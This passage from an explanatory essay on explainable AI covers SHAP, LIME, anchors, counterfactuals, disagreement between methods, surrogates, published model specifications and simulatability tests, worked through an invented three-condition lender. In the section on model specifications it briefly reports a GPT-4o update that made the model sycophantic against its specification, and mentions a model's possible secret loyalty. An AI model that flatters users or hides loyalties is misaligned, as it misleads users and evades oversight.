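| Job, savings, income | +1/8 | +1/2 | −1/4 |
| Income, job, savings | +1/4 | +1/8 | 0 |
| Income, savings, job | +1/2 | +1/8 | −1/4 |
| Savings, job, income | +1/4 | +1/2 | −3/8 |
| Savings, income, job | +1/2 | +1/4 | −3/8 |
| **Average** | **+7/24** | **+7/24** | **−5/24** |

The three averages add up to 9/24, or 3/8, which takes the average rate of 5/8 to A's output of 1. The general formula for feature i, out of n features, is:

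φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! × (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

T is a set of features already known, |T| is the number of features in it, and v(T) is the expected output when only those features are known. The sum runs over every set that leaves out feature i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in T come before i, and the second is how much the expected output changes when i is then added. For A's job, T can be empty, income alone, savings alone, or both. The formula gives 1/3 × 1/8 + 1/6 × 1/4 + 1/6 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2, which is again 7/24.

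Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only division in which the values add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Exact values take a lot of computation because even twenty features form more than a million sets. Programs therefore usually estimate the values from a sample, for instance with an approximation called Kernel SHAP.

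From these values, a user can conclude that, compared with the average applicant, A gained from having a job and an income and lost from having no savings. It does not follow that A should start saving, since the lender has already approved the application. The user also cannot tell that the job and the income help only in combination, because the same values would be just as plausible for a lender that awarded separate points for each.

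SHAP also requires a decision about how to represent unknown features. One common version fills them in with values from other applicants, ignoring any connection with the known features. That is harmless for this lender because the three conditions are independent. But suppose steady jobs and sufficient incomes always came together. This version would then run the model on applicants who don't exist, with a steady job but not a sufficient income, and would give A's lack of savings −1/6, whereas a version restricted to combinations that occur would give −1/12. *RelShap* (2026) reports a similar effect in an experiment with age and life stage as features. Kernel SHAP shifted more credit from age to life stage as impossible combinations of the two became more common in the sampling.

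### Anchors: a rule that is enough for the output

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who invented LIME, later criticised it in *Anchors* (2018) for leaving users unsure which other inputs an explanation applies to. Their example is a model that judges whether a sentence is favourable. In "This movie is not bad", the word "not" counts in favour, but a user who applies this to a sentence containing "not good" will be wrong.

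An anchor is an if-then rule made from features of the input. As long as the rule holds, changes to the other features almost never alter the output. An anchor's precision is the proportion of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same output as the original input, and its coverage is the proportion of all inputs that satisfy the rule. Ribeiro and colleagues required a precision of at least 0.95.

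The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each stage the program samples inputs that satisfy the candidate rules, runs the model on them, and keeps the most precise candidates. It returns the rule with the greatest coverage among those that reach the required precision. For applicant A, "has a steady job" and "has sufficient income" each have a precision of 3/4, and "has no large savings" has a precision of 1/4. None of these is precise enough, but "has a steady job and sufficient income" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 1/4. Adding the lack of savings would leave the precision at 1 and halve the coverage. So A's anchor is "if an applicant has a steady job and sufficient income, the lender approves".

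This anchor lets the user firmly predict the decision for about a quarter of all applicants, whatever their savings. It gives no information about the rest, half of whom the lender also approves. Most anchors are also less certain than this one. If the precision is 0.95, one in twenty of the inputs that satisfy the rule may get a different output, and the user can't tell which. That precision holds only for inputs like those the program sampled.

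Anchors are least helpful for borderline decisions. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, a model gives a man a 57 per cent chance of earning more than $50,000 a year. The anchor needs nine conditions, including his country, race, age range, marital status and occupation. A user could learn from it that the decision was close, but hardly anything about how the model would classify other people.

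### Counterfactual explanations: the smallest change that flips the output

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) intended such explanations for people affected by decisions. Their paper, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have been offered it with £45,000.

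To find a counterfactual for an input x, a program looks for a new input x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part penalises x′ if the model's output f(x′) is far from the desired output y′, and the second penalises x′ if it is far from the original input. The program raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. Searches from different starting points may find different counterfactuals, and Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several.

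Applicant A has two counterfactuals that each change one fact. The lender would have refused A without the steady job or without the sufficient income. A rejected applicant would probably find counterfactuals more useful. For example, someone with a job but neither sufficient income nor savings could get approval by acquiring either one.

Savings can affect the lender's decision even though neither of A's counterfactuals includes them. With large savings, A could lose the job and still get the loan. Wachter and colleagues warn against inferring that a factor is irrelevant because a counterfactual leaves it out. In one experiment, they trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance test, and computed counterfactuals for five students. For both of the Black students, the counterfactual changed their race to white, which is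 evidence that the prediction depended on race. For the three white students, race stayed the same in the final version of the experiment, but this is no evidence that race played no part in their predictions.

In the same experiment, the suggested changes depended heavily on how distance was measured. With a simple measure, the program suggested grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, which no student could have. When the researchers adjusted for how much each feature normally varies, the grade averages stayed the same and the test scores changed instead. Even a possible change may be unrealistic if nothing else changes with it. The calculation treats A's job and income as separate, but a person who loses one may well lose the other.

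### One decision, several correct answers

For the same approval, the four methods give these results:

| Method | Question about A | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | How does the output vary with each feature among applicants like A? | Job and income raise it; lack of savings lowers it or makes no difference, depending on σ |
| SHAP | How much does each feature account for the gap between A and the average? | Job +7/24, income +7/24, no savings −5/24 |
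| Anchors | Which of A's features are enough for approval? | Job and income together |
| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that would lead to refusal? | Losing the job, or losing the income |

The lack of savings counts against A under SHAP, might count for anything from 0 to −3/4 under LIME, and does not appear in the other two explanations. None of these answers is wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, that it usually makes little sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct. Each method defines importance through assumptions, such as what to compare the input with and which neighbours count, and an attribution has meaning only relative to those assumptions.

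This defence of the methods is reasonable, but it relies on readers knowing that a different method can give a different explanation. If a bank displays the numbers under the heading "Why we approved this applicant", a loan officer has no reason to suspect that another method would have left savings out.

### Disagreement in practice

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. They counted it as disagreement when the methods picked out different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed. One had seen two explanations of a loan refusal that disagreed on whether bankruptcy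 counted towards the refusal or against it.

The researchers then compared six attribution methods on four datasets. One dataset contained seven features of criminal defendants whom the COMPAS tool had scored. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' rankings of the features were negatively correlated for several defendants, meaning that features near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods disagreed more on news articles, where every word is a feature. Most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words in the same position. But LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on photographs, where the features were large patches of the image.

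Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Fourteen of the participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness. Fourteen people are too few for precise percentages, but the reasons are worrying because someone who chooses the explanation that fits their intuition is selecting for plausibility, and will tend to discard explanations that reveal something unexpected about the model.

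These participants were also experts who could run several methods. A user typically receives one explanation and never learns that there was a conflict.

Explanations from a single method can also disagree. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, notes that the choice of reference input can strongly affect an attribution. LIME and Kernel SHAP also rely on random samples, so their attributions can vary between runs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured this variation by repeating each method on the same input, then tested the effect of replacing exact ages with age bands. The change in the attribution for age was larger than the variation between runs in all six tests of Kernel SHAP, but in only two of the six for LIME. Without the repeat runs, the researchers could have mistaken random variation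 for an effect in the other four LIME tests.

### When a user can rely on an attribution

The disagreements do not make attributions arbitrary. One way to check them is to remove the features they rank highest and see whether the output changes. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) did this with six models that predict how goods are transported. Removing SHAP's top five features shifted the predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points on average and changed 22.5 per cent of the predictions. Removing five random features shifted the probabilities by 4.7 points and changed 5.2 per cent of the predictions. LIME did nearly as well as SHAP. A user of these models could reasonably believe that the top-ranked features mattered. But two different lists can both pass this test, and passing it does not establish that each feature's attribution has the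 right size or sign.

Attributions are less dependable when features overlap. Suppose a bank trains a model on data in which job and income are almost interchangeable. The model may rely mainly on job, while a retrained version may rely mainly on income and be just as accurate. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under such conditions no ranking can order every pair of features, be faithful to each model, and stay stable from one model to the next. If the two features have equal effects, switching to a version of SHAP that accounts for the overlap does not help, and it would be more honest to report them as tied.

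Attributions also differ between models that agree on a decision. Across 20 datasets, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared the attributions of different models that gave the same prediction for the same case. In 76.8 per cent of these pairs, the models' top three features differed by at least one. The paper traces this to real differences between the models, so the attributions may correctly reflect how each model works. After a system is updated, earlier explanations may therefore no longer apply, even if its decisions look the same.

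In text, words often matter in combination, like A's job and income. A system that checks claims against evidence has to notice that a name in the claim also appears in the evidence, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that separate scores for single words cannot show that connection. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compared scores for single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases on two language models. Removing the top-scoring single words changed the output most effectively, but pairs of phrases did most to improve predictions of the output. AI models made those predictions in place of users, so the results don't show which type would help a person.

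Even a careful reader may learn nothing about a model's outputs on other inputs from an explanation of a single decision. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs on other inputs that the original output alone left open. They prove that SHAP is uninformative in this sense if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, because such a tree can produce the same SHAP values for one input while behaving in any way on any finite set of others. SHAP becomes informative if the user knows that the tree has a limited depth.

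Anchors and counterfactuals follow the same pattern, with one exception each. An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 is informative even for complex models, because it guarantees the output for a whole region of inputs. A counterfactual known to be the nearest one is also informative for such models, because every closer input must get the original output. In practice, the search methods that programs use cannot guarantee that a counterfactual is the nearest one.

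These proofs concern tables of data and what a user could infer with certainty. Real models are rarely as erratic as the worst case, and Günther and colleagues accept that the explanations can still help users explore data or find faults in a model. They are more concerned about high-stakes decisions, where people expect to draw reliable conclusions. They propose giving users information about the model along with the explanation, such as a limit on how complex it is or how abruptly its output can change. For the invented lender, it would be enough to say that the decision depends on only three yes-or-no conditions.

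## Explaining how a system behaves in general

A loan officer who knows why a system approved one applicant still needs a general explanation to deal with the others. A general explanation describes how the system behaves across many inputs. Some researchers build these from explanations of single decisions, and others describe the whole system directly.

### From one applicant to the whole policy

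A's anchor, that applicants with a steady job and sufficient income get approval, leaves out applicants the lender approves for their large savings. Suppose the officer takes the anchor for the whole policy and expects the lender to refuse everyone else. Three of the eight equally common kinds of applicant have large savings but lack a steady job, sufficient income or both. The lender approves all three, so the officer is wrong about them and right about the other 62.5 per cent of applicants. Someone who had never seen an explanation and always guessed "approve" would be right just as often.

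The anchor was correct, but the officer wrongly added "and nobody else". A more careful officer would predict approval for the quarter of applicants whom the anchor covers and guess about the rest. Since the lender approves half of the rest, this officer would also be right 62.5 per cent of the time on average, but would know which quarter of the predictions were certain.

Anyone who offers explanations of decisions as a way to understand a system is relying on an argument with three premises, though people seldom spell it out:

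1. The explanation is accurate for inputs close to the one it explains.
2. That neighbourhood covers the cases the user will meet.
3. The user can tell where the neighbourhood ends.

A's anchor is perfectly accurate, and its conditions show where it applies, but it covers only a quarter of applicants. LIME and SHAP values don't come with conditions showing where they apply. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they warned that a feature can matter a great deal to a model overall but hardly at all near one input, or the reverse. For example, savings determine most of the lender's decisions, but adding savings would not have changed the decision for A.

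### Accuracy close to the input

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple text classifiers that used at most ten words per review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90 per cent of those words. But to predict the next output, a user also has to know which way a change in a feature will move the output.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that some popular methods cannot guarantee even that. Its main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as the average output. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's value depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients multiplies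 each feature's change from a reference input by the output's average sensitivity to that feature along the path from the reference input to the actual one.

The theorem assumes that the feature can take many values and that the baseline includes some outside the neighbourhood. It also assumes that the model comes from a family flexible enough to behave one way inside the neighbourhood and quite differently outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify, but a lender's model with three yes-or-no conditions does not.

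Under these assumptions, any attribution is compatible with any behaviour near the input. Suppose a rule for reading attributions gives the result "rising" at least 80 per cent of the time for every model whose output rises with income. The rule will then also give "rising" at least 80 per cent of the time for some model whose output falls with income. In the worst case, no rule is better than guessing without looking at the attribution.

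The reason is easy to see in a model with only one feature. Suppose a model scores applicants by income alone, and gives 0.6 to someone earning £30,000 and 0.5 on average. Since the values must add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average, income gets +0.1, whether the score rises or falls as income increases from £30,000. An applicant who takes the positive value as a reason to earn more may therefore be moving towards a refusal.

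Such proofs depend on awkward models that training may rarely produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They then used a fixed rule, with no people involved, to judge from the attributions whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to chance in almost every test. LIME and two methods based on the slope of the output did much better than chance on some of the tables, but no method did so on the images. The failure therefore extends to ordinary trained networks, although it is not universal. Bilodeau and colleagues add that nobody can tell in advance which method will work without strong knowledge of the data and the model.

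Their remedy is to test the model directly. They calculate that, if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs would show whether a model is sensitive to ten pixels where a watermark appears, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90 per cent. To answer a single question about income, the loan officer would do better to rerun the model a few times with different incomes than to consult a chart of SHAP values.

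### How far the neighbourhood reaches

An explanation may also be inaccurate because somebody made it up. A company that screens job applications, for instance, might invent explanations to look fair. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines whether applicants could detect this by pooling the decisions and explanations they received.

One way to audit explanations treats each one as a region around an input, together with a simple rule that should match the model inside that region. Anchors fit this description exactly. LIME and gradient-based methods fit it approximately, but SHAP does not fit, because it is unclear what region a SHAP value applies to. An explanation is bad if its rule disagrees with the model on more than a chosen share γ of the region. The auditor must estimate what fraction of the explanations are bad from a random sample of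 inputs with their outputs and explanations, and cannot run the model on any other inputs.

The difficulty depends on λ, the share of all inputs that fall inside the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove, for data in which at least one feature varies continuously, that the auditor needs a sample of roughly 1/λ or more. With fewer inputs, whatever method the auditor uses, there is a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time. They also prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, a sample of this order is enough:

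1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

ε₁ is the error the auditor will tolerate in the threshold γ, and ε₂ is the error the auditor will tolerate in the final estimate. The term 1/λ appears because the auditor can test a rule only on other inputs that happen to fall in its region. A's anchor would be easy to test, since about 25% of applicants have both a job and an income.

Most regions are far smaller than that when a model has many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. Any straight-line explanation of a point on the outer sphere either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of its region or has a region containing at most 3^(1−d) of all inputs, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one input in a billion.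 They argue, without measuring it, that explanations of photographs are similarly narrow, because a map of the important pixels in one picture gives almost no information about the next picture.

The premises about accuracy and coverage are therefore in tension, since a simple rule often has to apply to very few inputs to be accurate. The paper concludes that users without access to the model can never be sure such explanations are genuine, and that an independent auditor with access is needed to check them. Even a successful audit would only establish that the rules match the model's outputs, and an explanation that matches them can still mislead.

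The user also has to know where an explanation stops applying. Günther and colleagues describe two models that have the same counterfactual for the same input. In a shallow decision tree, every input near the counterfactual gets the same new output, but in a random forest, which combines many trees, the output changes back after a tiny step. The user can't tell from the explanation which model it came from. Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful explanations for all its decisions only if it is already simple, and they prove one version of this for tables of data.

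### Putting many explanations together

If one explanation covers too little, a user can read several, but not thousands. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore designed SP-LIME to choose a few that differ from one another. The program first runs LIME on every input in a collection and records the absolute value of the weight each explanation gives each feature. It scores each feature's overall importance as the square root of the sum of these absolute values. Then it picks inputs one at a time, each time choosing the one whose explanation adds the most importance from features not yet covered, until it reaches the number of explanations the user is willing to read.

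Suppose that, for the lender, LIME considers only applicants who differ from the one being explained in a single condition. SP-LIME would first pick someone with no savings and either a job or an income but not both, since gaining savings or the missing one of the two would have secured the loan. The second pick would be A or the other applicant with just one of the two, because either would add the remaining feature. In both cases, the two explanations let an officer work out the decision for six of the eight kinds of applicant, far more than A's anchor does, but only if the officer knows that each explanation covers no more than one changed condition.

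SP-LIME also helped people choose the better of two classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues used two versions of their classifier for messages about atheism and Christianity. The original version scored 94.0 per cent on held-out messages but only 57.3 per cent on real web pages. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored 88.6 and 69.0 per cent, so anyone relying on the held-out scores alone would have chosen the wrong classifier. People with no training in machine learning read six explained messages and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. According to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), 75 per cent chose correctly when the messages were picked at random, and Ribeiro and colleagues found that SP-LIME raised this share considerably. However, the participants only had to choose between two models, which is easier than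 predicting outputs.

The method can be slow because it needs a LIME explanation for every candidate. Ribeiro and colleagues took about ten minutes to explain one output of a large image network, so 1,000 photographs would take about a week on the same equipment.

SHAP values are easier to combine. Practitioners commonly average the absolute values for each feature over many inputs and rank the features by the result. *Explainable AI for Trees: From Local Explanations to Global Understanding* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents a version for tree-based models. For the lender, the averages over all applicants are 3/8 for savings and 1/8 each for job and income. An officer could correctly conclude that savings matter most. But a lender that approved anyone with savings and anyone with neither a job nor an income would have the same averages. A chart that also showed the direction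 of each effect would distinguish the two lenders.

Practitioners also use these averages to decide which features they can ignore. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a feature can affect the output even when its average is exactly zero. In the paper's constructed example, the data have two features and lie on a ring. The output clearly depends on both features, yet one of them has a SHAP value of zero at every point of the ring. SHAP also runs the model on combinations of feature values that never occur in the data, and the researchers chose the outputs there to cancel the feature's effect. If practitioners randomly shuffle each column of the data before computing the values, a small average does guarantee that the feature has little effect on the predictions. Shuffling takes little computation, so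 they can do it routinely.

No such fix exists for the general problem. Günther and colleagues prove that if one SHAP explanation is uninformative about a family of complex models, any finite number of SHAP explanations is uninformative too. The same is true of slope-based explanations, counterfactuals that need not be the nearest ones, and imperfect anchors that do not overlap. A sufficiently complex model's outputs can fit each explanation in a tiny part of the input space and be anything on the other inputs a user might check.

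But a good guess is often enough for users. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its outputs to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using, and 10 trusted the classifier. After seeing which parts of the pictures LIME highlighted, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it. The explanations did not prove that the classifier would call the next husky in snow a wolf, but the students had good reason to expect it. The experiment had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow anyway. Günther and colleagues leave open what users could learn from many explanations if they settled for high probability rather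 than certainty.

### Readable models, rule sets and surrogates

The alternative is to start with the whole system. If the model is simple enough, users can read it, as Rudin recommends. The lender's model could be written as three rules: approve anyone with large savings; approve anyone with a steady job and sufficient income; otherwise refuse. This rule set differs from a collection of anchors mainly in its last rule, which decides every case the others don't cover.

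A rule set can be the model itself or a surrogate for a more complex one. With a surrogate, the user needs to know how often the two agree. These are four descriptions that the officer might receive or infer:

| Description of the policy | Agreement with the lender | Wrong about |
|---|---|---|
| Approves only people with a job and an income | 62.5% | People with savings but not both a job and an income |
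| Approves only people with savings | 87.5% | People like A |
| Approves people with savings, or with a job and an income | 100% | Nobody |
| Gives 1 point each for job and income and 2 for savings, and approves at 2 points | 100% | Nobody |

The points system is a perfect surrogate even if the lender never uses points to make its decisions. An officer can safely use it to predict those decisions, but not to infer how the lender makes them.

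The savings-only description is the best possible with a single condition. It is right about seven of the eight kinds of applicant and wrong only about A. General explanations usually leave out exceptions like this to gain breadth. A's anchor would be more useful to an officer handling A's file, while the savings rule would be more useful for planning for the next thousand applicants. The agreement figure also depends on who applies. If half of all applicants were like A, agreement would fall to 50 per cent or less.

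Developers can restore the exceptions by adding rules, but people can use only a limited number of them. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which people could predict the outputs of a linear model with two features but not those of one with eight.

Arora and colleagues found the same limit with a different surrogate. They trained BERT, a neural network for text, to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, then trained a linear model to reproduce BERT's predictions on about 13,700 more reviews. The linear model matched 88.2 per cent of them. Some participants saw the 20 words that the linear model weighted most heavily for each prediction, along with highlighted words in each practice review. Afterwards, without this help, they had to guess BERT's predictions on new reviews and edit the reviews to make BERT less confident. They reduced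 its confidence by 23.6 percentage points on average, compared with 9.2 for people who saw no explanations. But over the whole study they guessed its predictions correctly only 55.7 per cent of the time, no better than the 57.1 per cent of the group without explanations. Highlights produced by LIME did not help with either task.

The participants had evidently learned something true about BERT. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few links between words and verdicts without understanding how all the words in a review combine. A surrogate's agreement with the original model is therefore an upper limit on what users can learn from it, and they may learn much less.

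### Published statements of intended behaviour

No short set of rules can predict everything a language model will write, but a company can publish a description of how it wants the model to behave. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The document covers, for example, how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts between those instructions and respect users' freedom. The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), commits the company to giving people insight into the important rules behind its models' behaviour, mainly through the document itself.

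Such a statement can support predictions. Suppose a developer builds a service on an OpenAI model and tells the model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. Someone who knows that the developer's instruction takes priority will expect one haiku. But the rule describes what OpenAI wants the model to do. Unlike a surrogate, it isn't derived from the model's outputs, and the model may not follow it. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) mentions an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree, contrary to OpenAI's specification. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that published specifications are likely to help the public only when there is evidence that models follow them.

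OpenAI has since published results on how well its models follow its specification. For *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used AI models to help write 596 short conversations, each testing one of 225 points in the specification. The AI model GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses. GPT-4o complied in 72 per cent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent. The tests used everyday text conversations and did not include attempts to trick the model or long tasks for agents. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because they did not weight the cases by importance or by how often they arise in real use.

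Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models from outside the companies that made them, using AI models to write 2,360 prompts and judge the responses. When a company's own model did the judging, Anthropic's models followed Anthropic's principles 82 per cent of the time and OpenAI's followed the Model Spec 76 per cent of the time. Google's models scored 64 per cent, but they were tested against 2022 rules for a system called Sparrow, and Chan notes that it is unclear whether those rules still apply to Google DeepMind's models. The researchers selected prompts to draw out both good and bad responses, so these percentages do not measure how often the models follow the rules in ordinary use.

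Some of the failures were due to mistakes by the judges or problems with the specification. One of OpenAI's rules is that models should help prevent imminent harm, but give only generic advice and a disclaimer. The judges marked several models down for explaining how to perform CPR, although Ahmed and colleagues considered these explanations to be in the spirit of the rule. A user reading the same rule could easily have disagreed with the judges and predicted that a model would explain CPR.

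Specifications also leave things out. Chan points out that a developer is unlikely to publish an objectionable behaviour, such as a model's secret loyalty to someone. Pressure to report high compliance could also lead developers to write vaguer rules or drop the ones that models often fail to follow, which would raise the scores but leave users knowing less about what to expect.

A system's behaviour is hardest to predict when the principles in its specification conflict. Future of Life Institute's *Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) criticised Anthropic's approach for leaving the intended behaviour open by having the model balance competing principles. When Anthropic tested requests that set helpfulness against avoiding harm, it found that models had different patterns of refusal. A user who knows every principle that applies to such a request may still be unable to tell which one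 the model will put first.

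## Predicting the system as a test of understanding

Researchers can directly test whether someone who has read OpenAI's Model Spec knows what its models will do by asking that person to predict some outputs and comparing the predictions with the actual outputs. The same test works for SHAP values, anchors, rule sets and written explanations. OpenAI can measure how often its models follow the Model Spec, but the result does not show whether a reader knows what the models will do.

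### Two tests and how to score them

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two such tests, and Hase and Bansal (2020) adapted both and ran them with students in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In one, forward simulation, a person predicts the system's output on a new input. For example, a loan officer who has studied some of a lending system's decisions might predict whether it will approve an applicant who has a steady job but lacks sufficient income or savings.

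In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input and its output, then predicts the output for an altered version of the input. For example, a loan officer who knows that a lending system approved applicant A predicts whether it would still have approved A if A had no job. Doshi-Velez and Kim had suggested asking people to edit the input themselves until the output changed. Hase and Bansal supplied the edits, which made it easier to collect many answers.

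The simplest score is the simulatability gain:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

A gain of five percentage points is modest if people started at 50 per cent, but it is all that anyone could achieve if they started at 95. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

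For the invented lender, always guessing "approve" is right for 62.5 per cent of applicants. Measured against that baseline, the explanations from the previous section score as follows:

| What the officer believes | Accuracy | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial rule: the lender approves only people with a job and an income | 62.5% | 0 points | 0 |
| Savings rule: the lender approves only people with savings | 87.5% | 25 points | 2/3 |
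| Full rule: the lender approves people with savings, or with a job and an income | 100% | 37.5 points | 1 |

An explanation that reduced the officer's accuracy to 50 per cent would have a normalised gain of −1/3. An explanation can change the officer's predictions and still score 0, as the partial rule does. An officer who always guesses "approve" is wrong about the three kinds of applicant whom the lender refuses, and believing the partial rule replaces those mistakes with mistakes about three kinds whom the lender approves.

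The normalised score is also unstable when the baseline is high. If people are right 95 per cent of the time without explanations, each percentage point of accuracy changes the score by 0.2, so a few lucky guesses can make an explanation look good.

### Four faults in the tests

Hase and Bansal found faults in earlier tests that could make explanations look more or less useful than they were. In three earlier studies, people predicted the system's output on the same input that the explanation was about. Many explanations reveal that output. LIME, for instance, reports an estimated probability for it, so a participant could copy the answer. Hase and Bansal instead tested people on inputs without explanations. In their counterfactual test, people saw an explanation for the original input but not for the altered one.

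Earlier studies also lacked a proper baseline. People can learn a good deal about a system from examples of its outputs alone. In the forward test, Hase and Bansal first showed participants 16 examples without explanations and asked them to predict the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. Participants then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but participants had also seen the examples and attempted the questions a second time. A control group that went through both rounds without explanations would have shown how much this repetition helped.

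Participants may also succeed by ignoring the system and giving the correct answer to the underlying question. One model in the experiment classified film reviews as favourable or unfavourable and was right 81 per cent of the time, so anyone who always judged the reviews correctly would match it 81 per cent of the time without knowing anything about it. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal chose inputs so that the model was right on half of them and wrong on the other half, with equal numbers of each label. Someone who always gave the true label would then score only 50 per cent. In the counterfactual test, they chose alterations that changed the output half the time, so repeating the original output would also be right only half the time. Because of this balancing, participants see many more of the system's errors than they would in ordinary use, so their scores do not show how well they would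 predict it there.

The last fault is letting people skip items. An officer who knows only A's anchor could answer for the quarter of applicants who have both a job and an income, skip the rest, and score 100 per cent, the same as an officer who knows the full rule. Hase and Bansal required an answer to every item so that narrow explanations had no advantage.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) deal with narrow explanations differently, using two separate scores. Precision is the share of correct predictions among the altered inputs for which an explanation implies an answer, and generality is how varied those inputs are. A's anchor would have perfect precision but low generality. Separate scores are more informative than one combined score, provided that researchers report both.

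With all four controls in place, few of the five explanation methods that Hase and Bansal tested clearly helped participants predict the system. Poor recall may explain some of the failures, because participants could not look back at the examples while making predictions in the forward test, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned.

### Choosing the altered inputs

The result of a counterfactual test also depends on which alterations the researchers choose. Mayne and colleagues identify three ways to choose badly.

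The first is to change too few features at once. Many researchers have changed only one at a time, which cannot show whether an explanation captures how features work in combination. Suppose an applicant to the lender has no job, no sufficient income and no savings. Gaining only a job or only a sufficient income would not change the refusal, but gaining savings would. An officer who believed that only savings matter would predict all three results correctly. The officer would be wrong only if the researchers gave the applicant both a job and a sufficient income, which together would reverse the refusal.

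Altered inputs can also be unnatural. One program that Hase and Bansal used turned a sentence about a bittersweet film "rich with human events" into one about a teary film "vibrant with devoid events". They admit that no real review would read like this, but defend such inputs because the model will still respond to them and they want to assess all its possible behaviour. That is a reasonable aim for a developer, but a user has less reason to care how a system handles such unrealistic sentences.

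Finally, a correct prediction may depend on information the explanation leaves out. In an example Mayne and colleagues take from Chen and colleagues, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. A person must then predict whether the model would also answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A bill does weigh about a gram, but the person can't predict the answer without knowing what weight the model would give for a bill. A wrong prediction would not count against the explanation, which was about comparing weights.

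Chen and colleagues tell participants to follow the explanation wherever it is relevant and to fill any gaps with ordinary human knowledge, because checking what the model treats as true in every case would take too long. This makes the task manageable, but the model may not share that knowledge. If a model's explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, people will expect it to answer "yes" when asked whether pigs can. A model that did not class pigs as omnivores would answer "no", and the test would mark its explanation as misleading even though the explanation and the answer are consistent.

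To avoid all three problems, Mayne and colleagues use real records from datasets on subjects such as heart disease and income. For each record they look for another that differs in one or two features, so the alterations are realistic and some change two features at once. But the method needs a large table of real cases, which rarely exists for the open-ended questions people ask language models.

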